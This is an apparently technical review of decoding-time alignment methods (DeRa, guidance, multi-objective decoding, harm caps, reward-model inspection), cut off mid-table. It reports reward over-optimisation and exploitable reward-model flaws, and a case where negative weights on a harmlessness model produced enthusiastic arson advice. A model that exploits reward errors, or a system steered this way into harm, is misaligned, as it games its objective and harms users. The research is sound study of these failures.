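Trying six values of the temperature λ normally takes six training runs. Decoding-time realignment, or DeRa, approximates the results of all six with one trained model. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024) derive the method from the implicit reward in *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models*.

1. If training at temperature λ reaches its optimum pλ, then log(pλ(y)/p0(y)) equals r(y)/λ minus a constant.
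2. Multiplying this by w gives w·r(y)/λ minus another constant, which is the same reward at temperature λ/w.
3. The model for temperature λ/w is therefore proportional to p0(y) · (pλ(y)/p0(y))^w.

The software applies this one token at a time, by combining the raw token scores of the two models:

z = w · ztuned + (1 − w) · zbase

At w = 0 the result is the base model, and at w = 1 it is the tuned model. Setting w to 0.5 imitates training at twice the temperature, and setting it to 2 imitates training at half the temperature. The third step is exact for whole answers, but the token-by-token version has the same kind of error as in DExperts.

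Liu and colleagues compared DeRa, which imitates retraining, with models they actually retrained. In a toy task, summaries earned a reward of 0 if their length fell within a set range and −1 otherwise. DeRa and the retrained models earned similar rewards and wrote summaries of similar lengths. Both also over-optimised, with the overall quality of the summaries falling as more of them met the length target.

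In a more realistic test, they trained a model to summarise Reddit posts at λ = 0.1, then used DeRa at six values of w from 0.5 to 10. A larger language model judged the summaries of 1,000 posts. DeRa's scores were close to those of models retrained at the equivalent λ, even for w above 1, and both sets of scores showed that λ = 0.1 had been too high. A developer can therefore use DeRa to find a good λ and retrain once at that value, which takes two training runs instead of six.

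In other tests, very high weights made the output worse. Asked how to make a fake credit card, a 7-billion-parameter chatbot gave instructions at w = 0 and firmly refused at w = 1. At w = 10 it still refused, but it ran words together. A model that had to rewrite arguments without inventing new ones did this well at w = 2, but at w = 5 it copied them word for word and added stray characters.

DeRa roughly doubles the time and memory needed to generate text, because it runs both models. Averaging the two models' weights avoids the extra time and memory but performed worse. *Flexible Realignment of Language Models* (2025) instead trains a single model to reproduce the combined distribution, and *DeRaDiff* (2026) adapts DeRa to the denoising steps of diffusion models.

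### What strong guidance does to images

Image generators routinely use classifier-free guidance at strengths well above 1 because this makes the images match the prompt better. Dai and Du describe this as trading diversity for fidelity. Suppose a number x represents an image, all images follow N(0, 4), and images that fit the prompt follow N(1, 1). The target distribution at guidance strength w is proportional to p(x | prompt)^w · p(x)^(1−w), which is normal with mean 4w/(3w + 1) and variance 4/(3w + 1).

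At w = 1, the result is N(1, 1), as it should be. At w = 7.5, a common setting for Stable Diffusion XL, the mean is 1.28 and the variance is 0.17. The outputs vary much less than real images that fit the prompt, and their mean has shifted from typical examples of the prompt towards those that differ most from images in general. In practice, strongly guided images tend to have similar layouts, oversaturated colours and simplified detail.

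One remedy is to apply guidance only in the middle steps of sampling. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues proposed this in 2024, after finding that guidance does harm at high noise levels and little good at low ones. In the first steps, strong guidance pushes every sample towards the same few layouts before much of the image exists, and by the last steps the content is already settled. Limiting guidance to the middle steps preserves more variety and saves computation, since each unguided step runs the network once instead of twice.

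Autoguidance, which Karras and colleagues introduced in the same year, changes the term itself. Ordinary guidance subtracts the output of a model that isn't given the prompt, so a higher strength pushes the image towards the prompt and away from everything else. Autoguidance subtracts the output of a smaller or less thoroughly trained version of the same model. Both models are given the same prompt and differ mainly in how many mistakes they make, so the subtraction pushes the image away from the weaker model's mistakes. A developer can then raise image quality without narrowing the range of images as much. The method requires a weaker model whose mistakes resemble those of the main one.

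### Subtracted terms without a valid distribution

Subtracting one bell curve's energy from another's can leave a flat line, which is not a valid distribution. The strength at which this happens depends on the two widths. Let the base distribution be N(0, σ1²) and the unwanted one N(0, σ2²), and subtract the unwanted energy at strength α. The result is proportional to

exp(−(x²/2) · (1/σ1² − α/σ2²))

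This is a bell curve only if the second bracket is positive, which gives Dai and Du's condition that α·σ1² be less than σ2².

If the base distribution has variance 1 and the unwanted distribution has variance 2, α must stay below 2. The composed distribution has variance 2 at α = 1, 4 at α = 1.5, and 20 at α = 1.9. At α = 2 the curve is flat, and above that the formula gives higher values to outputs further from the centre. Small changes in α therefore matter most just below the limit, and with learned terms the limit isn't known in advance.

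Classifier-free guidance also subtracts a distribution, but it raises the weight w of the prompted model as well. Its α in this condition is (w − 1)/w, which is always below 1. For bell curves with the same centre, guidance is therefore safe at any strength if images that fit the prompt vary no more than images in general.

Language models choose from a finite vocabulary, so the probabilities for the next token can always be normalised, but a similar fault can still appear. Suppose the base model gives a nonsensical token a probability of one in a million, and an anti-expert gives it one in 10 billion. Dividing by the anti-expert's probability multiplies the token's weight by 10 billion, which can put it ahead of every sensible choice. Alignment-aware decoding prevents this by filtering out unlikely tokens.

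### Whether a KL limit is enough

Limiting the KL divergence is the standard protection against over-optimisation in fine-tuning, and a composed system can use the same limit. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) show that this limit can fail completely. They write the learned reward as the true value plus an error, and examine how quickly extreme errors become rare. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential, and light-tailed otherwise.

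Suppose the learned reward's error on a base model output exceeds t with probability 1/t². A second model behaves like the base model except that it gives such outputs with probability 10/t. Its average learned reward is higher by about 10 or more, since these outputs each receive a reward of at least t. For t = 1,000, it differs from the base model in 1% of its outputs and has a KL divergence of about 0.08. For t = 1,000,000, the learned reward rises as much, but the divergence is only 0.00015. The average true value hardly changes because nearly all the outputs are still the base model's. Kwa and colleagues prove that with heavy-tailed errors and a light-tailed true value, the average learned reward can be arbitrarily high while the KL divergence approaches zero.

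Composition normalises the tilted distribution by the average of exp(r/λ) over the base model's outputs. If the reward is heavy-tailed, this average is infinite at any strength 1/λ above zero, so the formula defines no distribution. A real model with a length limit has finitely many outputs, so the average is finite, but a few outputs with extreme reward errors can still receive almost all the probability.

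Kwa and colleagues also show that weakening the KL penalty raises the true value without bound if the error and the true value are light-tailed and independent of each other, and the true value has no upper limit. The normal example breaks two of these conditions. Its error, 0.1x², is light-tailed, but it depends on the same x as the true value, and the true value can never exceed 2.5. Over-optimisation therefore begins once the KL divergence passes 12.5. Kwa and colleagues expect that real reward errors won't be independent of the true value either.

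To see which case applies in practice, Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models. The scores that Starling 7B-alpha gave to 16,000 texts from a Llama chatbot looked roughly normal, and therefore light-tailed. They also searched for strings of tokens with unusually high scores. A chatbot that used the highest-scoring string in 1% of its answers would have a KL divergence of 13.35 and gain less than 0.03 in average reward, which makes this a very inefficient way to exploit the reward model. Current reward models may therefore be safe from the catastrophic case, though future ones may not be. Kwa and colleagues conclude that KL penalties alone cannot explain why RLHF works as well as it does. A developer can rule out the catastrophic case by capping the reward, though a capped reward can still be wrong.

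### The same failure after fine-tuning

Fine-tuned models over-optimise in the same way. Liu and colleagues cite a 2020 experiment in which Stiennon and colleagues trained summarisation models to different KL divergences and asked people to rate the results. Ratings improved at first, then declined as the models fitted the reward more closely. Since KL-regularised fine-tuning and composition have the same target, quality under a bad reward peaks at the same strength for both.

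An adjustable strength makes a poor choice easier to correct. If a developer has fine-tuned the model in the normal example to a strength of 10, they can't get back to 5 from the fine-tuned weights alone. If they have also kept the base model, they can run DeRa at w = 0.5, which gives exactly the distribution at strength 5 in this example. With a separate term, they only have to change one number. An adjustable strength can also differ between prompts, as in *Best-of-Tails*, while an ordinary fine-tuned model has the same λ for all of them.

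The learned reward keeps rising past the strength at which quality peaks, so the developer needs another measure of quality, such as human ratings, to find that peak. Rating outputs at six strengths takes the same effort whether they come from six training runs or from one adjustable term. Huang and colleagues add that the point at which extra samples start to hurt may be impossible to know for an individual prompt. Anyone who can adjust the strength can also raise it beyond the range the developer tested, so the system needs an upper limit based on those ratings.

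## What happens when terms conflict

When a developer combines several preference terms, their relative strengths determine which one prevails when they conflict, and conflicts are common. In *Unlocking Decoding-time Controllability*, Fu, Hou and colleagues (2025) used separate reward models to score the helpfulness and harmlessness of answers from Phi-2, a small language model, to two sets of prompts. Answers that scored higher on helpfulness tended to score lower on harmlessness, with rank correlations of −0.51 and −0.61 on the two sets.

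Adding energies usually gives a result even when the terms are incompatible, use different scales or measure overlapping things. Each of these problems distorts the result differently and needs a different remedy.

### Incompatible terms

Suppose one model generates numbers from N(3, 1) and another from N(−3, 1). The normalised product of their densities is N(0, 0.5), so 84% of the combined model's outputs lie between −1 and 1. The mean of this compromise is three standard deviations from the mean of either original model. Either model alone would generate a number at least that far towards the other's mean only about once in 740 draws.

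An equal mixture of the two models puts 2% of its outputs between −1 and 1. Nearly every output is likely under one model and very unlikely under the other. Which result is better depends on what the numbers stand for. If they stand for the length of an answer, a medium length may satisfy both preferences. If one end stands for French and the other for English, a text that is half French and half English satisfies neither preference, so the "or" operation is a better choice than the product.

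The normalised result, N(0, 0.5), doesn't show that the two models had different centres, but the normaliser Z does. Z is the product's total before division, and here it is only about 1/8,100 of what it would be if both models had the same centre. Software that multiplies language models' next-token probabilities computes a similar total at every step, so a developer could log very low totals as a sign that the terms conflict.

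### Terms on different scales

Dai and Du warn that rewards learned from comparisons have no natural unit. This affects systems that generate several candidates and choose between them by a weighted sum. In *Swiss-Knife*, Karmakar, Parvatikar and colleagues (2026) show that a term's influence on the ranking is proportional to its weight multiplied by the standard deviation of its scores across the candidates.

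Suppose helpfulness scores have a standard deviation of 4 and harmlessness scores a standard deviation of 1. With weights of 0.5 each, helpfulness has 80% of the influence. Equal influence would require weights of 0.2 and 0.8, which look heavily biased towards harmlessness.

Karmakar and colleagues propose normalising each term by subtracting its average over the current candidates and dividing by its standard deviation. They prove that each term's influence then equals its weight, whatever its original units. Normalising changes which weights lead to each trade-off, but not which trade-offs are possible.

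Standardizing each reward across the candidates discards information. If all the candidates are about equally harmless, dividing by a tiny standard deviation magnifies differences that don't matter. If all of them are dangerous, subtracting the average hides this. Another option is to rescale each reward by its range, but *Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026) points out that the developer must know the range in advance. The paper instead scores each answer against the rest of its batch, with similar results.

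Fine-tuning has the same problem, and normalising is not always the right solution there either. *Preference-Conditioned Group-Relative Policy Optimization for Terminally Constrained Multi-Objective Control* (2026) considers costs that are already on a common scale, as fuel and repairs would be if both were priced in pounds. Normalising each cost separately then shifts every trade-off away from the intended one, except when only one cost counts. A developer therefore has to know whether the original units are meaningful before normalising.

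### Overlapping terms

Multiplying terms treats each as independent evidence. Suppose two classifiers use the same polite phrases as evidence and, starting from even odds, each gives odds of 4 to 1 that an answer is polite. Multiplying these odds gives 16 to 1, or a 94% probability, although the evidence supports only 80%.

Overlap also shifts the balance between preferences. If harmlessness, politeness and helpfulness each have a weight of one third, but the harmlessness and politeness terms both mainly reward refusals, refusing gets two thirds of the weight. Normalising the scales does not correct this. A developer can look for overlap by measuring how strongly the terms' scores correlate, then merge near-duplicates or reduce their weights. Voting theory has a similar problem with "clones", near-identical candidates whose presence can change who wins. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social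 Choice* (2026) lists vulnerability to clones among the faults that alignment methods inherit from voting rules.

Negatively correlated terms partly cancel, so the combined preference distinguishes less between answers and the base model's own probabilities matter more. For example, if two normalised terms each have a weight of 0.5, the standard deviation of their weighted sum is 0.71 when they are independent but only 0.45 when their correlation is −0.6.

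### Weighted sums and the trade-off curve

Most systems settle conflicts with a weighted sum of rewards. *Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes multi-objective decoding (MOD), which does this without access to the rewards. MOD needs a separate language model tuned on each reward, all from the same base model and at the same temperature λ.

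1. The model tuned on reward ri has probabilities pi(y) proportional to p0(y) · exp(ri(y)/λ).
2. Raising each model's probabilities to the power of its weight wi and multiplying them gives p0(y)^(w1 + … + wk) · exp((w1·r1(y) + … + wk·rk(y))/λ).
3. The weights add up to one, so p0 appears exactly once. The product is the base model tilted by the weighted reward.

The software applies this formula one token at a time and picks the most probable token. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that working token by token may make the output worse. However, MOD requires training fewer models. With three rewards and weights in steps of 0.1, there are 66 possible weightings, and MOD covers them all with three tuned models instead of the 66 needed to retrain for each weighting.

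Trying many weightings traces a trade-off curve, or Pareto front, which shows how much of one reward the system must give up to gain more of another. On summaries of Reddit posts, MOD's curve for quality and faithfulness was generally better than those from retraining for each weighting and from rewarded soups, which average the models' parameters. On dialogues, with helpfulness, harmlessness and humour weighted equally, MOD's overall reward was 12.8% higher than rewarded soups'. Retraining balanced harmlessness with humour better than MOD did. In a test on safety data, MOD did slightly worse than MODPO, which also retrains for each weighting.

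Shi and colleagues also combined three finished models tuned for coding, safety and general quality. The figures below are percentages.

| Weights (coding, safety, quality) | Coding | Mathematics | Reasoning | Toxic outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding model alone | 41.7 | 33.0 | 49.1 | 5.0 |
| Safety model alone | 26.2 | 45.5 | 48.3 | 0 |
| Quality model alone | 27.4 | 49.5 | 49.4 | 1.1 |
| 0.33, 0.33, 0.34 | 22.0 | 48.5 | 55.7 | 0.01 |
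| 0.57, 0.10, 0.33 | 35.4 | 49.0 | 55.0 | 0.63 |
| 0.75, 0.10, 0.15 | 45.1 | 44.0 | 53.0 | 0.58 |

With a weight of 0.75 on coding, the combination beats the coding model on all four measures. Equal weights give the best reasoning score but lower the coding score below that of every individual model. These results could not have been predicted from the weights alone. *Common-agency Games for Multi-Objective Test-Time Alignment* (2026) likewise describes linear blending of three reward models as most fragile near equal weights, where all three objectives compete.

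Cheng, Doudi and colleagues (2025) applied the idea to images in *Diffusion Blend*. They fine-tuned one copy of Stable Diffusion 1.5 to match prompts and another to produce attractive images. At each denoising step, their software takes a weighted average of the two models' predictions. This is only an approximation, and the error can grow when the KL penalty is very weak. The table compares methods at equal weights on 1,000 test prompts; higher scores are better.

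| Method | Prompt match | Attractiveness | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | −0.22 | −0.14 | 5.5 |
| Retrained for equal weights | 0.34 | 0.14 | 5.5 |
| Diffusion Blend | 0.27 | 0.21 | 11.1 |
| Diffusion Blend, one model per step | 0.31 | 0.14 | 5.6 |
| Rewarded soups | −0.12 | −0.04 | 5.5 |
| Guidance by reward gradients | −0.08 | 0.14 | 121.6 |

Diffusion Blend and the retrained model have the same average reward, 0.24, but divide it differently. The retrained model is slightly ahead when the weights are 0.2 and 0.8, in either order. The faster version of Diffusion Blend picks one of the two models at random for each step, using the weights as probabilities, and performs almost as well. Cheng and colleagues also report that the method still worked when they paired attractiveness with a reward for small image files, which favours smooth pictures with little detail. They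 had to rescale the attractiveness score by hand, from a range of 0 to 1 to a range of −2 to 2, to give it a comparable influence.

A weighted sum can't select every reasonable compromise. Suppose a candid answer scores 10 for helpfulness and 0 for harmlessness, a refusal scores 0 and 10, and a partial answer scores 4 and 4. Neither the candid answer nor the refusal beats the partial answer on both counts. But for any weights that add up to 1, one of those two has a weighted score of at least 5, while the partial answer always has 4. A system that picks the highest score will therefore never choose the partial answer.

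### Capping harm and solving for its weight

Instead of choosing a weight for harm, a developer can choose how much harm to allow and calculate the weight from that. Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, maximise helpfulness, minus the usual KL penalty, while keeping the average harm cost c at or below a limit. The best distribution has the familiar tilted form:

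p0(y) · exp((r(y) − μ·c(y))/λ) / Z

The dual variable μ measures how much the objective worsens for each small unit by which the developer tightens the limit. If the system already meets the limit without any penalty, μ is zero.

In the earlier example, answers A, B and C have base probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and helpfulness rewards of 0, 1 and 2. Suppose C also has a harm score of 2 and the others have 0. With λ = 1 and no harm penalty, C has a probability of 0.34, so the average harm score is 0.69. To lower the average to 0.2, the probability of C must fall to 0.1, which requires a penalty of 0.77 per unit of harm.

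For a real model, Chittepu and colleagues find the price by calibration:

1. Draw 20 answers to each of 2,000 prompts from the base model, and score them for helpfulness and harm.
2. For a trial price, weight each answer by exp((r − μ·c)/λ), normalise the weights for each prompt, and calculate the average cost.
3. Raise the price if the average is above the limit and lower it if the average is below. Repeat until the two match.

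The search for μ is reliable because raising μ never raises the average cost, and it is fast because every trial value reuses the same answers. Prompts in use may differ from the calibration prompts, so Chittepu and colleagues repeated the calculation on 10,000 random resamples of the data, which took about two minutes, and used a value of μ near the top of the resulting range. The developer then picks the answer with the highest r − μ·c from several candidates.

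The table shows results for a 3-billion-parameter Llama model choosing the best of 20 answers. Lower costs mean less harm.

| Limit on average cost | Price of harm | Average cost |
|---|---|---|
| −3.00 | 0 | −3.50 |
| −3.50 | 0.07 | −3.64 |
| −4.00 | 0.61 | −4.13 |
| −4.25 | 1.66 | −4.38 |
| −4.50 | 17.37 | −4.52 |
| −5.00 | No price is high enough | – |

The calculated penalty weight is a useful measure of conflict. Tightening the limit from −4.25 to −4.50 multiplies the weight by ten, because few of the base model's answers are any safer. The method also removes part of the scale problem. If a different cost model doubled every score and the developer doubled the limit, the weight would halve and the method would choose the same answers.

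The limit still has no plain meaning, though, because it is a cost computed by a learned model. Chittepu and colleagues used −4 for Llama but 0.8 for Qwen because the two models started from different levels of harm. A regulator would have to find out what kinds of answers either number allows before writing it into a rule.

The limit also applies only to the average. In the example with the candid answer, the refusal and the partial answer, suppose the developer requires an average harmlessness of at least 3. Ignoring the KL penalty, the model can meet this requirement by giving the candid answer 70% of the time and refusing 30% of the time. Its average helpfulness is then 7, compared with 4 if it always gives the partial answer, but most users get the dangerous candid answer. Chittepu and colleagues note that controlling average cost can miss rare but severe failures. For methods that steer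 each token, even the guarantee on the average does not hold exactly.

They compared their method with fine-tuned models on 1,024 prompts. According to separate reward and cost models, best-of-20 with the calculated price performed best among the inference-time methods. It was more helpful than SafeDPO, a fine-tuning method, and about as harmless. Safe-RLHF, which applies the same kind of limit during training, had the best overall balance of helpfulness and harmlessness. All three token-level methods were less helpful than the starting model.

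GPT-4o-mini, as a second judge, also ranked Safe-RLHF first and rated best-of-20 about equal to SafeDPO. But its ratings of best-of-20 hardly changed with the weight on the penalty, even when the weight was zero. Chittepu and colleagues attribute this to the judge's failure to separate helpfulness from harmlessness, since its ratings of the two had a correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.13 for the reward and cost models. They may be right, but the ratings would also hardly change if the penalty mostly affected details that only the cost model detects.

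### Protecting the worst-served objective

*Robust Multi-Objective Controlled Decoding of Large Language Models* (Son, Bankes and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that aims to maximize the lowest expected reward, with a KL penalty. The user doesn't have to set weights or a limit in advance. The method treats the problem as a game in which an opponent chooses the weights that give the system the lowest weighted reward, and the system chooses the best response.

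The software writes an answer in blocks of tokens. For each block, it draws several candidates from the base model, and a trained predictor for each objective estimates the reward the finished answer would get. Starting from equal weights, the software shifts weight towards the objectives that are doing worst, then keeps the candidate with the highest weighted score. At the optimal weights, all objectives with nonzero weight have equal expected rewards. When the KL penalty is weak, nearly all the weight can go to a single objective. Son and colleagues report higher worst-case rewards and win rates than other methods on tasks with up to ten objectives.

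Finding the objective with the lowest reward requires comparing rewards directly, so scale matters even more than in a weighted sum. Suppose an answer scores 2 for helpfulness and 1 for harmlessness. Harmlessness is lower, so the system tries to improve it. Adding 5 to every harmlessness score would make helpfulness the lower of the two, although it wouldn't change how a weighted sum ranks answers. Reward models trained on comparisons have an arbitrary zero, so which objective the system tries to improve could depend on an accident of training.

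People do not always want their preferences treated equally. For example, a joke-telling objective may not need protecting in a conversation about medication. *MATO* (2026) adjusts the weights during generation to help neglected preferences, but limits how far the weights can move from those the user chose.

### Five preferences in one image

In November 2026, Lu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Gradient Guidance for Test-Time Multi-Preference Alignment of Diffusion Models*, tested what happens when five preferences act on an image at once. Contrastive gradient guidance extends the expert and anti-expert approach of DExperts and cPGD to several preferences, each with its own pair of diffusion models. A further model, the anchor, keeps the images natural. At each step the software follows

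s = s_anchor + γ1 · (s_expert1 − s_anti1) + … + γ5 · (s_expert5 − s_anti5)

where each s is a model's score and each γ is a strength. The developer can choose the anchor and both models in each pair independently, including models that other people have already published. This is useful because a model with an unwanted trait, such as a strong cartoon style, is often easier to find than one that reliably avoids it.

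The five pairs used versions of SDXL:

- **General preference:** a model fine-tuned with DPO on human choices, against plain SDXL.
- **Safety:** a model fine-tuned for safety with MaPO, another preference-training method, against plain SDXL.
- **Red:** a model trained on reddened images, against one trained on images with less red.
- **Realism:** RealVisXL, a photographic model, against Animagine, an anime model.
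- **Prompt and quality:** a model fine-tuned with DPO on ImageReward's data, against plain SDXL.

Lu and colleagues set every strength to 1 and generated images for 500 prompts. They scored the images on five measures, and higher is better on each. PickScore and ImageReward predict human preferences. Safety is the share of images that pass a detector for sexual content, the red score measures the colour directly, and realism measures whether an image looks more like a photograph than an anime drawing.

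| Method | PickScore | Safety | ImageReward | Red | Realism |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain SDXL | 22.11 | 95.8% | 0.86 | 5.91 | 3.50 |
| DPO on human choices | 22.41 | 93.2% | 0.87 | 5.58 | 3.06 |
| MaPO for safety | 22.02 | 99.0% | 0.98 | 5.90 | 0.23 |
| DPO on ImageReward's data | 22.08 | 95.6% | 0.83 | 5.74 | 3.07 |
| Fine-tuning on red images | 21.95 | 96.8% | 0.78 | 7.32 | 2.79 |
| RealVisXL | 22.68 | 93.0% | 1.14 | 5.59 | 5.73 |
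| Reward steering, five rewards | 22.26 | 95.8% | 1.06 | 5.88 | 3.76 |
| Task arithmetic | 22.18 | 93.7% | 1.15 | 6.50 | 2.37 |
| Contrastive gradient guidance | 22.48 | 97.4% | 1.21 | 5.94 | 4.12 |

Reward steering resamples a batch of unfinished images according to the average of the five rewards, and task arithmetic merges the five experts. Contrastive gradient guidance was the only method that scored above plain SDXL on all five measures. It scored highest on only one of them, ImageReward, and second highest on PickScore, safety and realism.

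Some of its gains are small. The safety difference is eight images out of 500, and the margins of error overlap. A second run on another machine also improved all five averages, but the safety gain was only 0.6 percentage points. In that run, guidance beat plain SDXL on 79% of prompts by ImageReward and 73% by PickScore, but only 55% for red and 53% for realism.

Guidance's advantage over task arithmetic is also less clear than it looks in the table, because adding five full weight changes may disturb a model too much. Lu and colleagues tried smaller multiples of the changes on the first 200 prompts. At 0.2 to 0.5 of the full change, task arithmetic scored 3.4 to 3.6 for realism, compared with 2.6 for guidance on the same prompts. Guidance was still ahead on safety and red, and no single multiple matched it on every measure.

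The five preferences pushed with different force even at equal strengths. Averaged over the sampling process, the push had a length of 26.3 for the safety pair, 21.8 for realism, 10.8 for red, 9.0 for general preference and 4.7 for ImageReward. The ImageReward expert was also worse than plain SDXL on every measure, including ImageReward. The composed system's high ImageReward score therefore probably came mostly from the other pairs, such as realism, whose expert scored 1.14 on its own.

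A developer can combine the pairs with reward steering. The red pair alone raised the red score from 5.91 to 6.80 but lowered PickScore from 22.11 to 21.85. In this case, adding steering by PickScore helped resolve the conflict, raising PickScore to 22.26 and the red score to 7.02.

Lu and colleagues also tested a conflict between a user's request and a developer's rule. Some prompts asked for a picture in the style of Studio Ghibli or van Gogh, which the system was supposed to avoid, as a company might require for copyright reasons. They used a published model of each style as the anti-expert and compared this guidance to using a negative prompt, which lists words to avoid.

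On the Ghibli prompts, Lu and colleagues adjusted guidance until it removed as much of the style as the negative prompt did. They also scored whether the images looked like photographs (positive) or illustrations (negative). The original score was −1.78. The negative prompt raised it to +1.92, replacing the requested drawing with something close to a photograph, while with guidance it was −2.10. Guidance also kept the image closer to the original composition than the negative prompt did. With van Gogh's style, neither method turned the paintings into photographs. Each comparison used only 10 or 12 prompts that named the style, and they tuned the strength separately for each style.

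The method requires all the models to use compatible internal formats and noise schedules, so every experiment used SDXL models. The formula must also define a valid distribution, which is not guaranteed, and the sampler only approximates that distribution because of the noising mismatch in diffusion models. The method also takes far more computation than plain SDXL. Five pairs took 24.9 seconds per image and 45.7 gigabytes of memory, compared with 3.2 seconds and 11.5 gigabytes. Reward steering took 43.6 seconds with a single reward, but needed less memory than the five pairs.

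### Settling the same conflicts in training

Fine-tuning has to resolve conflicts between objectives before anyone uses the model. *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives* (2026) describes one way to do this. Each objective has its own direction for changing the model's weights, and these directions can oppose each other. The method corrects the combined direction to reduce the conflict, but limits the correction so that objectives assigned little importance don't gain too much influence. After training, the developer can't tell from the model's weights what compromise was made.

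Sometimes the conflict is between people. Suppose 60% of labellers prefer a candid answer and 40% a cautious one, and the base model gives both answers the same probability. A reward model fitted to the pooled choices gives the candid answer a reward 0.41 higher. At λ = 1, the fine-tuned model reproduces the 60–40 split. It gives the candid answer 88% of the time at λ = 0.2 and 98% at λ = 0.1. Developers usually choose λ to control over-optimisation, but their choice also determines how much the minority counts. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* calls this kind of aggregation "the hidden ballot in the loss function".

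A composed system with the same pooled reward would give the same result. Composition helps only if the developer keeps the two groups' preferences as separate terms, and a developer who fine-tunes can also train on separate rewards with explicit weights. *Alignment by Socialization* (2026), citing earlier work by Vamplew and colleagues, notes that writing a single reward may require knowing the right trade-offs in advance. With composition, developers can try several trade-offs and look at the results before choosing one. If they already know the trade-off and expect it to stay fixed, the results for Safe-RLHF and for models retrained at a given weighting favour training.

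Fine-tuning can also teach a model to weigh preferences differently in different situations, as Anthropic intends with Claude. Combining preferences at inference time with fixed weights gives caution the same importance in a question about cooking as in one about explosives, unless the developer adds a rule that changes the weights with the prompt.

### Who chooses the weights

The choice of method partly determines who decides how to resolve conflicts. A weighted sum lets a user set the balance for each request. A cap suits a company or regulator that wants to limit harm regardless of what users prefer. Even with worst-case decoding, someone has to choose the objectives and the scales on which to compare them. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) argues that social choice theory, the mathematical study of collective decisions, makes the normative assumptions behind such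 choices easier to see and compare.

Visible weights make it clear who set them, which is an advantage over a compromise hidden in training, but they can mislead people about the outcome. A company could truthfully publish equal weights for helpfulness and harmlessness even though helpfulness had most of the influence, either because its scores were on a larger scale or because another term largely duplicated it. To judge the weights' effect, an outsider would need to see each term's typical range, the correlations between terms, and the system's measured behaviour at the chosen weights and at nearby ones. A limit on outcomes, such as a maximum share of answers that human reviewers judge dangerous, would be easier to check than a weight.

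Users who control the weights can also make the output harmful. Shi and colleagues combined a helpfulness model and a harmlessness model with weights of 5 and −4, so that the harmlessness model pushed the output towards harm. The harmlessness score fell to −14.88, from −8.26 with the helpfulness model alone, while helpfulness stayed about the same. The system gave an enthusiastic answer to a question about setting fire to a house, although nobody had trained a model to be harmful. A service that lets users adjust the balance therefore has to restrict the weights they can choose, and the company or regulator that sets those restrictions makes part of the decision for them.

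## Whether separate terms are easier to inspect

An outsider can learn from published weights how much each preference term counts, but somebody has to inspect the term itself to find out what it favours. Advocates of composition expect this inspection to be easier when the term is separate from the model, and their claim is strongest for record-keeping.

### A log entry for one answer

The score of a composed answer is a sum, so the software can save every part of it. Suppose a user asks about taking ibuprofen with blood pressure tablets. One candidate answer explains the risk and suggests asking a pharmacist, while the other simply recommends a dose. An invented log might contain these entries:

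| Part of the score | Answer returned | Runner-up |
|---|---|---|
| Base log-probability | −42.0 | −40.5 |
| Helpfulness term, strength 1 | +1.2 | +2.0 |
| Harmlessness term, strength 2 | +3.0 | −0.4 |
| Brevity term, strength 0.5 | +0.6 | +0.2 |
| Total | −37.2 | −38.7 |

Both answers have the same normaliser, so the gap of 1.5 between the totals makes the first answer about 4.5 times as probable as the second. Without the harmlessness entries, the totals would be −40.2 and −38.3, and the second answer would be 6.7 times as probable as the first. The harmlessness term therefore changed which answer was more probable, and the developer can establish this without rerunning any model. The developer can also rescore the saved answers with a new version of the term and list the cases in which a different answer scores highest.

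A log for a fine-tuned model could show only the combined effect of its preferences, with no separate line for harmlessness.

The log is complete only if the system samples from the distribution its formula defines. Methods that multiply probabilities token by token also renormalise at every step, and this adjustment isn't part of any term. In the earlier example of two models that agree after X and conflict after Y, the text YB gets −0.80 from the first model and −3.00 from the second. The total, −3.80, corresponds to a probability of about 2%, but the system writes YB 25% of the time because renormalising adds 2.41. A log of token-by-token composition therefore has to record the normalisers as well as the terms.

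### Running a term by itself

The log shows that the harmlessness term lowered an answer's score, but not which kinds of text the term penalizes in general. Because the term is separate, an inspector can run it on any text, including text the system would never write.

In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) had ten open reward models score every token in their vocabularies as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" There were about 128,000 answers for models built on Llama 3 and 256,000 for those built on Gemma. Reward models with similar training, even from the same developer, ranked the words very differently. They overvalued common words, and their scores depended on how the question was framed. Some also gave very low scores to words for gay people, Black people and Jews, and one scored a word for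 Black people about as low as "killers". Christian and colleagues suggest that these low scores may be an unintended effect of training the models to be harmless.

In a rare direct comparison, the separate reward models were more informative than fine-tuned language models. Inspecting the fine-tuned models' next-token probabilities mostly turned up common opening words such as "The" and "A", though a different prompt might have worked better.

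Running a reward model on chosen texts shows which ones it scores highly, but not why, because the model is usually a large neural network itself. *RewardExplainer* (2026) generated possible explanations for one reward model's scores on 50 pairs of answers, then filtered them with counterfactual tests. This left six possible ways to exploit the model, including padding, prestigious-sounding language and numerical statements of uncertainty. Further training on data built from such findings made three reward models more resistant to these tricks. *Reward Auditor* (2025) tested 26 reward models on altered inputs and concluded that some may depend more on matching words than on meaning.

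### Scores built from named features

Another approach is to design the term so that people can read it. *Compositional Preference Models for Aligning LMs* (Go, Kruszewski and colleagues, 2023) replaces the single unexplained score with a weighted sum of 13 named features: helpfulness, specificity, intent, factuality, ease of understanding, relevance, readability, detail, bias, repetition, excessive length, failure to consider the user's preferences and failure to consider context.

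1. A language model scores the answer on each feature separately, following a written prompt.
2. The software rescales each feature to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 over the training data.
3. Logistic regression finds the coefficients λ1 to λ13 that best predict which of two answers people chose.

The reward of an answer y is λ1·r1(y) + … + λ13·r13(y), where each r is a rescaled feature score. The Bradley–Terry formula converts the rewards of two answers into the probability that people prefer one to the other.

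One published example compares two answers to a question about the history of the Mona Lisa. The correct answer attributes the painting to Leonardo da Vinci, and the invented one credits a "Gian Lorenzo da Sica" in the late 18th century. The table shows GPT-3.5's published feature scores multiplied by the three largest coefficients and rounded.

| Feature and coefficient | Correct answer | Invented answer |
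|---|---|---|
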